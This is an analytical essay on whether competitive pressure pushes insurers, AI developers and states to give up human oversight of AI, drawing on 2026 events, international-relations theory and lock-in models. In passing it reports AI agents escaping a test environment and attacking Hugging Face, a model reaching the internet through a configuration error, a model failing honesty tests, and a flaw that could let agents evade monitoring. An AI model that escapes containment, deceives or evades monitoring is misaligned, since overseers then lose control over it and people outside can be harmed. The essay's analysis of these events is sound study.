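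Comparing adopters with their direct competitors creates another difficulty, because adopters may take customers from those competitors. Suppose an insurer delegates and gains 5% more customers, all from a rival of the same size. The two firms' customer growth now differs by ten percentage points, although delegation added only five to the first insurer's growth. If the rival had also delegated, neither might have gained any customers. A large measured advantage for early adopters is therefore a poor guide to what an industry would gain if everyone adopted.

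Small firms may have had more to gain from robots than their low adoption rate suggests. AlphaGalileo's *The use of robots increases productivity in SMEs* describes a study of nearly 5,000 Spanish manufacturers over the same years, in which the smaller the firm, the more its productivity rose after adoption. Perhaps small firms couldn't afford robots, or the few that bought them were unusual. AI services cost much less to start using than robots, so their adoption could be less concentrated among large firms.

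### What AI statistics count

AI is spreading faster than robots did in France, at least by the number of firms using it. The share of US firms using AI, measured by the same Census Bureau question, rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (both August 2026).

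The share of US firms using AI counts each firm once, so it doesn't rise when AI users grow. It rises only if existing firms start using AI, new firms use it more often than old ones, or firms without it close more often. Turnover alone is unlikely to explain a rise of four percentage points in eight months. In Britain, about 12.6% of firms are new each year, or 8.4% over eight months. If the US rate were similar and closures were unrelated to AI use, about two-thirds of new firms would have to use AI to explain the whole rise. Most of it probably comes from existing firms starting to use AI.

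Profits don't seem to be driving the adoption of AI agents yet. McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) finds that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion are scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%.

That pattern fits badly with selection on realised profits, which would need AI users to be earning more already. It fits deliberate choice if boards expect the profits later, or imitation if they are copying firms that look successful. But the survey relies on managers' estimates, and a firm may win customers by cutting prices without becoming more profitable. To detect selection, a researcher would need to link each firm's use of AI to its later sales, market share and survival, as the robot studies did for employment.

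Even that would not settle the question about oversight. An insurer counts as an AI user whether it uses AI to summarise claims for its adjusters or lets AI refuse claims on its own. McKinsey's figure for agents comes closer, because agents carry out tasks rather than only answer questions. But a firm can run thousands of agents and still require a person to approve every payment they propose.

The robot studies have a similar gap. A robot that welds car doors takes over a worker's task, but a manager still decides how many cars to build. The studies show how a cheaper production method spreads, but they provide little evidence about whether firms give up the right to reject a machine's decision, or about errors that stay hidden until a court case years later.

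Better data on insurers would include the share of claims that AI systems settle without human approval and, for claims that an adjuster reviews, how long each review takes and how often the adjuster overrules the system. Review times and overruling rates would help distinguish real review from a ninety-second sign-off, although a low rate of overruling could also mean that the system makes few mistakes. With several years of these data and each insurer's claim volume, a regulator could apply the Price equation directly. Few datasets include even the share of claims settled without human approval.

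### What managers' reasons can show

A survey could instead ask managers why they adopted AI and offer "our competitors are using it" as an answer. A manager who ticks that box might have chosen deliberately, copied a rival, or feared that investors would blame her for waiting. Her answer shows that she was thinking about competitors when she decided, but not that she had lost customers because of their AI. It is some evidence against the view that firms in her industry never change their practices.

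Follow-up questions could help distinguish deliberate choice from imitation, but people tend to give tidy reasons for past decisions. A researcher would do better to read the papers the board saw at the time.

No survey of this kind can measure selection, because it reaches only managers whose firms still exist. Suppose 100 insurers kept sign-off and 20 closed. A survey of the other 80 might find that all were content with their decision and felt no pressure from rivals. The closures would appear only in the business register, and researchers would still have to find out whether keeping sign-off contributed to them.

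## How AI companies have acted under competitive pressure

Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI systems, and the press would notice if one closed, so replacement is easier to check among them than among insurers. The AI companies also explain many of their decisions in public, and at least one reports how much of its own research it hands to AI.

### How much research Claude leads

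Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The 26% covers work that Anthropic rates AL4, the level at which Claude leads and people supervise.

Anthropic designed this measure, applied it to itself and acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. If those models overrate Claude's part in the work, the true share is lower than reported. A constant bias is unlikely to explain such a large rise, but nobody outside the company has published a check of the results.

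The figure also isn't a share of delegated decisions, because it doesn't show whether the supervisors approve Claude's work before it takes effect.

The pressure on human review is clearer in coding. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how human review became the bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was producing most of the code. Suppose a change takes four hours to write and one hour to review. Dropping the review makes the work 1.25 times as fast. If AI cuts the writing to 15 minutes, dropping the review makes it five times as fast. So the reward for giving up oversight can grow as AI improves, even if review takes no longer than before.

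The 26% describes one company, so selection between companies can't explain the rise. The rise need not come from rivalry either, because a monopolist would also give Claude more work as Claude got better at it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* includes one measure of that improvement, a test in which AI systems rerun the analysis behind a published paper. The systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later.

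The evidence that rivalry matters comes from Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the core of the business plan is to have AI improve AI, and Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Anthropic also warns that misbehaving models could undermine its work because they "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Delegating research to AI despite this known danger looks like a deliberate choice. But lawyers write risk factors partly to protect a company from lawsuits, so the wording is weak evidence of what its leaders expect.

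### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lists the safeguards the company promises as its models become more capable. The policy used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

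Anthropic changed its pledge while its revenue was growing fast. Under pure selection, it would have kept the pledge and lost business to less cautious developers. The change is better evidence of strategic choice than any manager's account of his motives, because the revised pledge itself takes rivals' position into account.

If every developer followed the new rule, at most one would pause at any time, and often none would. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows four companies within 25 points of each other in March 2026 on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. Anthropic led OpenAI by 22 points, so voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 53% of the time. These votes are a rough guide to who leads in AI research, but a lead of this size would hardly count as significant.

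Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a collective solution in his 12 September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued that slowing down for "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time for safety research (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace across the industry and then cooperating globally. Anthropic committed unilaterally to the evaluators, but Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as confirming that the company will take the other steps only if the whole industry does.

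ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and that Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, but said Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026).

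Agreeing in a post requires no sacrifice. The evaluators could matter more, because in the repeated insurers' game a board can sustain restraint only if it can see whether its rival is still showing restraint. Evaluators would help rivals do this only if they could publish their findings.

On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary", and would not bend to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The promise did not mention competitors. It would require Anthropic to wait if it had an unsafe model and no lead, whereas the February policy, as Semafor described it, would let the company continue.

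Shareholders can't easily dictate Anthropic's decisions because its seven founders control 50.1% of the votes, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). But Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing power. Of that, $69.8 billion is due within a year, slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate.

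### Pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026. In July, its AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models meant for release for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

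In September, OpenAI paused training again after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments and fixed the weaknesses they found, so it relied partly on AI to decide when it was safe to resume training.

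The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research also found weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in 2026. One weakness could have let agents evade monitoring for hundreds of actions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

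OpenAI also cancelled the October release of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). OpenAI may have given up more here than in either pause, since it lost a product launch. The cancellation may also have been ordinary commercial caution, because customers might not have wanted a dishonest model.

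These decisions took effect within days, as the choice models predict, and OpenAI reversed the pauses almost as quickly. The decisions show that a leading developer can stop while its rivals are close behind, but a security failure prompted them, so it is unclear whether a developer would stop without one.

### Revenue, funding and staff

After the companies paused, their reported annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose. If market selection worked quickly against cautious companies, they should have lost ground.

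| | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, annualised revenue | Over $40 billion (mid-August) | $50 billion (October) |
| OpenAI, valuation | $852 billion (March) | $1.4 trillion, sought (late September) |
| Anthropic, annualised revenue | Over $65 billion (end of July) | $81 billion (November) |
| Anthropic, quarterly revenue | $11.5 billion (second quarter) | $17.0 billion (third quarter) |

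The table includes Anthropic because it also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). Its quarterly revenue comes from its filings, as reported by The Tech Portal. Its annualised figures come from Reuters's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026) and Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (2026).

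The OpenAI figures are much less certain. The first is from The Business Times's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (August 2026), and the valuations are from Reuters's *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (September 2026). The $50 billion figure is from Axios, and AFP repeated it in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic says revenue jumped to nearly $17B last quarter* (2026). About ten days earlier, Axios had put OpenAI's recurring revenue near $70 billion. AFP warns that OpenAI and Anthropic calculate annualised revenue differently.

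Even accurate figures couldn't isolate the effect of a pause. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, shortly after its first pause, so the launch could have hidden any loss. A delay in training would also show up in sales only months later, because customers buy finished models. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some training in the same summer, so neither can serve as a comparison for the other.

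Anthropic's growth slowed. Its revenue rose 145% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Those increases were about $6.8 billion and $5.4 billion. OpenAI had cut prices fivefold in July, and Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20% in September. These price cuts could explain the slowdown without the pause.

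Anthropic did not clearly lose large customers. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year* reports that more than 1,900 customers each paid Anthropic at least $1 million over the year to 30 September, nearly double the April number. That count could still include customers who left in September, so it would not show recent departures.

Investors bought $81.3 billion of Anthropic's shares in November, and the shares closed their first day of trading 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The offer price still valued Anthropic below the $2 trillion discussed in early October. The Straits Times' *Anthropic revenue jumps to US$16.8 billion in Q3 before IPO* mentions concern that hacking by rogue AI agents might affect the listing. Such incidents lead to pauses and also worry investors, so a fall in value after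 a pause could be due to the incident rather than the pause.

There is even less evidence about staff. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who wanted more caution, resigned in September. According to the website The State of AI, he had joined because of the company's reputation for safety and found safety work hard to protect while competitors were moving ahead. One resignation can't establish a pattern, but it suggests that a developer may also lose people by not pausing.

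### Seventeen changes of leader

The research institute Epoch AI (2026) counts 17 changes of leader on its capability index from February 2024 to June 2026, or about one every seven weeks. None of the six developers in Stanford HAI's top tier (Anthropic, xAI, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek) closed in that time, although xAI became part of SpaceX. Stanford HAI's list dates from March 2026, so it would omit any developer that had failed by then, but it includes OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the main contenders in 2024. Developers that fell behind regained the lead by releasing better models, which is change within firms in the terms of the Price equation.

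But selection doesn't require closures, because customers can switch developers, sometimes very fast. Yeni Şafak reports that freely downloadable models handled 13% of text traffic on the developer platform Vercel in April 2026 and more than half in August. For that shift, the displacement formula gives a growth gap of at least 5.7 a year, enough for a rival type of model to fall from 90% of traffic to 10% in about nine months. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending on Vercel, so less business moved than the traffic shares suggest.

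The absence of closures is therefore evidence only against the version of the selection claim in which cautious developers disappear. Testing the weaker version would require knowing whether developers with less human oversight grow faster. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about twelve times what it had been a year earlier, so it is clearly succeeding with customers. But it advertises its caution while handing a growing share of its research to Claude, so its success could be evidence for or against the weaker version. A comparison would require the share of AI-led work at its rivals, measured in the same way.

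Investors' preferences are just as hard to infer. David Hsu of the Wharton School said in CBS News's *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that Anthropic "is asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI". The same investors were also backing a company that Amodei had promised would slow down if necessary.

Unlike the insurers, AI rivals also profit from each other's growth. Google holds a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the IPO offer price. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business up to $120.5 billion for computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. At full capacity, the bill is about $3.1 billion a month, more than half of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter. A rival that loses customers to Anthropic may therefore recover some of the loss through its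 stake or its computing contract.

The 2026 pauses were probably too short to show much about any of this. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, so a developer that released nothing for a year while its rivals continued could lose most of its business. An 11-day pause is about 6% of six months, and Amodei's extra year or two would be 33 to 66 times as long as that pause.

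A developer that tried a long pause alone would probably see the financial cost quickly. Five customers supply about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, and many of its customers can cancel at any time, according to *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026). But Anthropic's $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September would more than cover the next year's purchase and lease commitments. It could therefore lose many customers, and its leaders would still have time to end the pause before competition drove it out of business.

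## States: conquest, imitation and the automation of armies and administrations

A state that falls behind its rivals usually has even longer to change course than an AI company with billions of dollars in cash. But it can still lose a war, and scholars of international relations have argued for decades over whether the threat of defeat shapes states as the threat of bankruptcy shapes firms.

### Waltz on selection and socialisation

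The political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the classic account of competition between states in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Because no world government protects states from each other, each has to provide for its own security. Waltz compared states to firms in a market and borrowed economists' idea that competition can shape behaviour even if nobody plans the result.

One of Waltz's mechanisms is selection. States that neglect their security grow weaker, lose territory or disappear, while states with better practices gain influence. The other is socialisation, in which states copy successful rivals and come to follow shared norms. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71, the other continental powers and Japan copied its general staff, the trained officers who planned its wars. Britain and the United States didn't, which Waltz attributed to their being outside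 the immediate competition. His example of conformity to shared norms was the early Soviet Union, whose diplomats soon learned to behave much like those of other states.

Waltz did not think states had to reason well for this to happen. According to John Mearsheimer's *Reckless States and Realism* (2009), Waltz told a 2008 conference that he didn't like the word "rationality", and his theory predicts that states will quite often ignore the balance of power and suffer for it. Mearsheimer is also a realist but assumes that great powers mostly think strategically. Theorists of war therefore disagree about choice and selection much as theorists of firms do.

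Waltz pointed out that selection is weaker among states than among firms, because many firms die but few states do. States can gain and lose power without dying, but if elimination is rare, much of the similarity between them probably comes from governments copying one another or working out what they need.

### Dafoe on competition and technology

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now works at Google DeepMind, applied this kind of argument to technology in the 2015 article that *Gradual Disempowerment* summarises. The article is about technological determinism, the view that technology drives social change more than people's wishes do. Critics of this view point out that wherever they look closely, they find people arguing and making decisions. Dafoe thinks the critics can be right about single decisions and the determinists about long periods.

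In a February 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Dafoe compared a new technology to an open door and said that competition "forces us through". Many groups can ignore the technology at first, but if one group gains an advantage by using it, the others eventually have to adopt it or lose their resources to that group.

This mechanism involves both deliberate choice and selection, since the groups that adopt are choosing or copying, while selection works against the groups that lose their resources. It leaves the length of "eventually" unspecified. Dafoe warns that people can waste their efforts on a system that pushes back with equal force, but the strength of that resistance depends on what states have lost by refusing to change.

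### How often states disappear

Tanisha Fazal's *State Death* (2007) counts 207 states that existed at some time between 1816 and 2000, of which 66 died, 50 of them violently. It defines death as losing control of foreign policy to another state. Until 1945, a state died about every three years on average. Violent deaths have been rare since. North Vietnam took over South Vietnam in 1975, and Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, but a US-led coalition restored Kuwait within seven months.

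Even at the old rate, conquest would be slow to change how states use AI. Suppose there are 50 equally large states, and 45 of them keep people in charge of their weapons. If a delegating state took over one of the 45 every three years, the share of the world under human control would take 120 years to fall from 90% to 10%.

That calculation also assumes that conquerors defeat only states that keep human control. Fazal found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were the most at risk. Poland's position between Germany and the Soviet Union probably contributed more to its conquest in 1939 than the performance of its ministries did. When conquest depends on geography, it does little to spread any practice.

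Fazal attributes the decline in state death after 1945 largely to a norm against conquest, which the United States supported. Victors now more often replace a defeated government but let the state survive, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003. As with the insurer whose board dismisses a cautious chief executive, the organisation survives under leaders who may change its practices. Russia's attempt to conquer Ukraine shows that the norm isn't secure.

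### Whether war selected better armies

Historians of the "military revolution" argue that constant warfare forced European states to develop disciplined infantry, fortresses that could resist cannon, and the taxes to pay for both. These advantages then supposedly let them conquer much of the world.

Jason Sharman disputes this in *Empires of the Weak* (2019). For most of the period from 1500 to the late eighteenth century, Europeans overseas fought with small forces of adventurers and chartered companies, which were very different from the armies at home. They often held their ports because Asian and African rulers tolerated them. When the English East India Company went to war with the Mughal Empire in 1686, it lost and had to pay an indemnity and ask the emperor's pardon.

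Sharman also doubts that war could have selected better armies in the way the theory requires. For that to happen, states would have had to be eliminated often, and because of how they fought. Rulers also could not easily learn what worked, because big wars were infrequent, many things decided them, and conditions had changed by the next one. The managers Alchian described had the same trouble working out why a competitor had done well.

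Copying is easier to document. In *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army* (2007), João Resende-Santos studied how Argentina, Brazil and Chile adopted foreign military systems. Chile hired German instructors in 1885, although it had just beaten Peru and Bolivia. Argentina, which saw Chile as a threat, hired Germans around 1900. Brazil was under less pressure and moved later, hiring a French mission after Germany lost the First World War. These countries copied whichever foreign power had won most recently, and they moved faster when a neighbour was reforming its army.

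However, states often don't copy each other's military innovations. Michael Horowitz, in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), argues that adoption depends on how much a new way of fighting costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it. Aircraft carriers are expensive and require a navy to change a great deal. Every navy could see what carriers did in the Pacific in the Second World War, yet only a few have built fleets around them. Other states can ally with a carrier power or invest in submarines and missiles that threaten carriers. By this reasoning, cheap drones that steer themselves should spread quickly, but armies should be slower to let AI plan their campaigns, because AI would then do much of the work of senior officers.

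In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) question whether aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons are good precedents for AI. Most theories of military innovation are based on such narrow technologies, but AI has more in common with the steam engine, electricity and the computer, which found uses throughout the economy. Armies took decades to absorb electricity. If AI follows the same path, no single war is likely to show which states adopted it correctly.

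### Human judgment in the use of force

US policy doesn't require a person to approve every strike. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many kinds of autonomous weapon before the armed forces develop and field them. But a commander could satisfy the directive by deciding in advance where a weapon may operate and what it may attack, and then letting it select targets itself.

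China has called for a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defines narrowly. In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks, it described such weapons as lethal, free of human involvement throughout the task, impossible to stop once launched, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. The ban would therefore seem not to cover a weapon that its operators can stop after launch.

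The two countries have found it easier to agree about nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use them. A state whose missiles can survive a first strike gives up little by keeping humans in control, because it gains almost nothing by firing back a few minutes sooner.

In Ukraine, giving up some control over drones has immediately made them more effective. Jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot during the final approach, so some drones steer themselves into the target after the pilot picks it. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raises hit rates from 10–20% to 70–80%. The pilot still approves the attack, so this isn't delegation, but he can't call it off once the link fails.

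Fibre-optic cable is another answer to jamming, and it keeps the pilot in control. In 2024, Russian forces began using drones that trail a cable, and Ukraine copied them. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break, but it carries the pilot's commands all the way to the target. The need to defeat jamming therefore doesn't determine whether a person stays in control.

Both armies changed their drones during the war, though neither state disappeared. Selection can still operate inside an army. Ukraine awards its units points for hits confirmed on video, and units can spend the points on more drones. If self-steering drones hit more often, the units that use them will get more equipment, much as a cheaper insurer gets more customers. But the government designed this contest and could award points for something else.

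Governments can put similar pressure on suppliers. Armies that depend on private companies for AI expertise give up some control over how they use it. In early 2026, the Pentagon tried to regain some of that control by seeking to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, for which it considered current AI too unreliable. In late February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. OpenAI then reached an agreement with the Pentagon that it said contained similar limits. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

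Here a buyer rewarded and punished suppliers according to the limits they set, so the pressure came from outside the company, as the selection explanation requires. But a few officials chose to apply that pressure, and they could reverse their decision. The pressure also had little visible effect on Anthropic's size. The company's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, roughly a day's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The designation put more than the contract at risk, because it could deter defence contractors from using Claude.

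### Automated benefits in Australia and the Netherlands

A benefits agency faces even less competition than an army does. Claimants can't take their case to a rival agency, and an agency that makes bad decisions doesn't lose its share of the work. Within one country, the selection term in the Price equation is therefore close to zero. Ministers and officials have to decide to automate, and they will stop only if somebody makes them.

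In 2015, Australia began the scheme that became known as Robodebt, which compared people's benefit records with their annual tax records. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost her job and claimed benefits until June. Her pay averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the 26 fortnights of the tax year. The system could assume she had earned that much in every fortnight she was out of work, and demand the benefits back unless she proved otherwise. At its height, the automated scheme raised about 20,000 mismatches between the two sets of records a week, roughly as many as officials had previously investigated in a year.

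A member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled in 2017 that averaging couldn't prove a debt, but the department neither appealed nor changed its method. It stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts only in November 2019, when a claimant, Deanna Amato, challenged hers in the Federal Court and the government conceded. In 2020 the government promised to refund A$721 million, and in 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel".

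From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit by their risk of error or fraud. Not having Dutch nationality could raise an applicant's score. Officials reviewed the high-scoring applications but could not see the reasons for the scores, so they lacked the information they needed to oversee the system and correct its errors.

People caused much of the damage themselves. The authority demanded a whole year's benefits back over small mistakes, and the country's highest administrative court accepted this until 2019. By an early official estimate, the authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents, and some lost their homes. Lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament pursued the case for years. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the treatment of the families in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. Prime Minister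 Mark Rutte's party still won the most seats in the March 2021 election.

Robodebt was mostly arithmetic, and neither system was much like current AI. Pressure from courts, parliaments, journalists and the families, rather than competition from a better-run agency, forced both governments to withdraw their systems. No rival gained an advantage while the systems operated, and none punished either country for withdrawing them. Even so, the withdrawal took more than four years in Australia.

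### Assadi's conditions for choosing the future

Selection that is weak today could become stronger later. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi describes an "evolutionary future" in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming. Humanity as a whole could not choose whether to farm, because global coordination was impossible.

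Assadi accepts that choice and copying now matter more than selection. For instance, many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels. He thinks this puts them at an economic disadvantage, yet the restrictions last. He offers two reasons why this freedom to choose may be temporary. First, most societies are far richer than survival requires, but if growth reaches a physical limit and populations keep rising, they may no longer be able to afford costly preferences. Second, technology changes so fast that the best institutions for one period go out of date before they spread everywhere. If progress slowed, selection would have time to spread them.

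This second reason implies that selection between states should be weakest while AI is improving quickly, which is when governments will make many of their decisions about delegating to it. If they delegate in those years, they will mostly do so by choice or by copying other states.

Assadi argues that humanity could avoid an evolutionary future through a world government, strong coordination between states, or a strong advantage for defence over attack.

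A world government could ban practices that help a state compete but that few people want. Such a government might form if states ceded power to global institutions or if one state conquered the rest. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%. A similar jump could take a country that has 15% today to about 95%. Even that might not be enough for conquest. North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output but far more than a twentieth of its influence, because it has nuclear weapons and artillery aimed at Seoul.

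Coordination can work without a world government. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day, policing the system themselves. Countries also cooperated to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Arms control is harder, because a state may be unable to prove its strength without revealing secrets, or to convince others that it won't make new demands later. Assadi discusses having states deposit large sums that they forfeit if they break a treaty, and "treaty bots", robots that rivals would build together to enforce a treaty.

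Rivals may not be able to trust a machine they built together. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote software that looked legitimate but contained a hidden cheat, for use in an imaginary disarmament inspection. The winning program could pass off an object with very little nuclear material as a warhead, which would let a state get credit for destroying weapons it had kept. Inspectors checking whether a drone waits for human approval would face a similar problem, and the owner could change the software after they left.

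A strong defensive advantage removes the need for an agreement. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands could ignore the spread of farming as long as farmers had no ships that could reach them. A state with a secure nuclear arsenal has some of the same protection, and could probably keep requiring human approval to use its other weapons at little risk to its survival. It might still lose influence or lose a war fought far from home.

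Assadi uses these conditions to set a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future. The bound is the probability of no world government, multiplied by the probability of no strong coordination given that, and by the probability of no strong defensive advantage given both. Assadi doesn't endorse any particular numbers, but estimates of 70%, 60% and 50% would give at least a 21% chance, provided humanity doesn't go extinct or lose control to AI first. Getting the bound below 1% takes about 80% confidence in each of a world government, strong coordination and a strong defensive advantage. That is a lot of confidence in a world government, since there has never been one.

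The bound rests on the assumption that competition must determine the future if all three conditions are absent. Today there is no world government, coordination is patchy and defence protects only some states, yet by Assadi's own account governments still choose much of what they do. His argument therefore concerns the very long run and is little help in predicting how many decisions states will hand to AI in the next few decades.

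Assadi also thinks that advanced AI could help people choose their future. AI systems don't age, and people might be able to reset them if their goals drifted, so an AI system could uphold a decision long after the people who made it had died. Treaty bots rely on the same idea, so a treaty that kept people in charge of their weapons might depend on an AI system that no government could overrule.

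## When the human-run alternative has disappeared

When Australia and the Netherlands withdrew their automated benefit systems, both still had officials who could decide cases and courts that could overrule them. If every insurer has delegated its claims decisions to AI, the industry may have much less to fall back on. How hard it is to return to human sign-off depends partly on whether the practice has become rare or disappeared.

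### Recovery from 1% and from zero

Suppose sign-off has fallen to 1% of the market when conditions change, perhaps because courts start awarding heavy damages for wrongly refused claims. Insurers with sign-off now grow faster than delegators by s′ a year. For sign-off to regain half the market, its odds have to rise from 1/99 to 1. Under the displacement formula, this takes ln(99)/s′, or about 4.6/s′, years. That is about 92 years if s′ is 0.05, or about nine years if it is 0.5.

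Starting from 0.01% instead of 1% would double these times. From zero, sign-off can come back only if a new insurer starts with it or an existing one takes it up again.

A rare practice can disappear by chance, and the risk depends on how many firms keep it as well as on their share of the market. In an industry of 200 equally large insurers, 1% of the market is two firms. If only two firms still use sign-off, and each has an independent 5% chance a year of closing for unrelated reasons, there is a 41% chance that both will be gone within 20 years. If ten smaller insurers with the same risk of closing shared that 1% of the market, the chance of losing them all would be about 1%.

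Re-entry doesn't speed up selection. A newcomer with 0.1% of the market and a 5% growth advantage would take 138 years to reach half of it, unless other boards copied it or worked out for themselves that sign-off had become profitable.

### The cost of bringing sign-off back

A board that works this out still has to pay for the return. Let d be the number of points a year by which sign-off now beats delegation, K the one-off cost of hiring and training adjusters, and δ the discount factor from the repeated insurers' game. The advantage is worth d/(1 − δ) in total, so the board brings sign-off back only if

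d > (1 − δ)K.

If d is between zero and (1 − δ)K, delegation persists even though any insurer would choose sign-off if it had both adjusters and AI in place. With the rehiring cost of 6 points from the earlier example and δ at 0.9, this range is 0 to 0.6 points a year.

Uncertainty about future conditions widens the range. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that conditions permanently shift back in favour of delegation. The board then multiplies next year's advantage by 0.72 instead of 0.9, and d has to exceed 1.68 points.

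K probably also rises as sign-off disappears. Soon after the first dismissals, an insurer can rehire experienced adjusters who are looking for work. Twenty years later, it may have to set up a training course that no other insurer needs. If K reached 30, d would have to exceed 3 points a year, which was an insurer's whole yearly score when both kept sign-off.

The economist W. Brian Arthur analysed this kind of trap in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In one of his examples, people choose one after another between technologies A and B. The first adopter gets 10 from A or 4 from B. Every ten adoptions of A add 1 to its value, and every ten adoptions of B add 3. B would be worth more than A if each had been adopted by the same number of people and that number was above 30, but each person in turn gets more from A. After 50 adoptions, A is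 worth 15 and B is still worth 4, so the next person would need a subsidy of 11 to choose B. After 100, the subsidy would be 16.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have questioned how often industries stay stuck with a worse technology. They argue that the owner of a better one can profit by subsidising early users and charging later ones. The objection is reasonable for a patented machine, but nobody owns human sign-off, so no company could recover the cost of reviving it for a whole industry.

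### Four kinds of loss

Several different losses can make delegation hard to undo, and most of them don't require any firm to close.

| What has gone | Can it go without any firm closing? | What a return needs |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that practise sign-off | Only if they change their practice | New firms, or a change of practice |
| People who can judge a claim | Yes | Teachers, practice and time |
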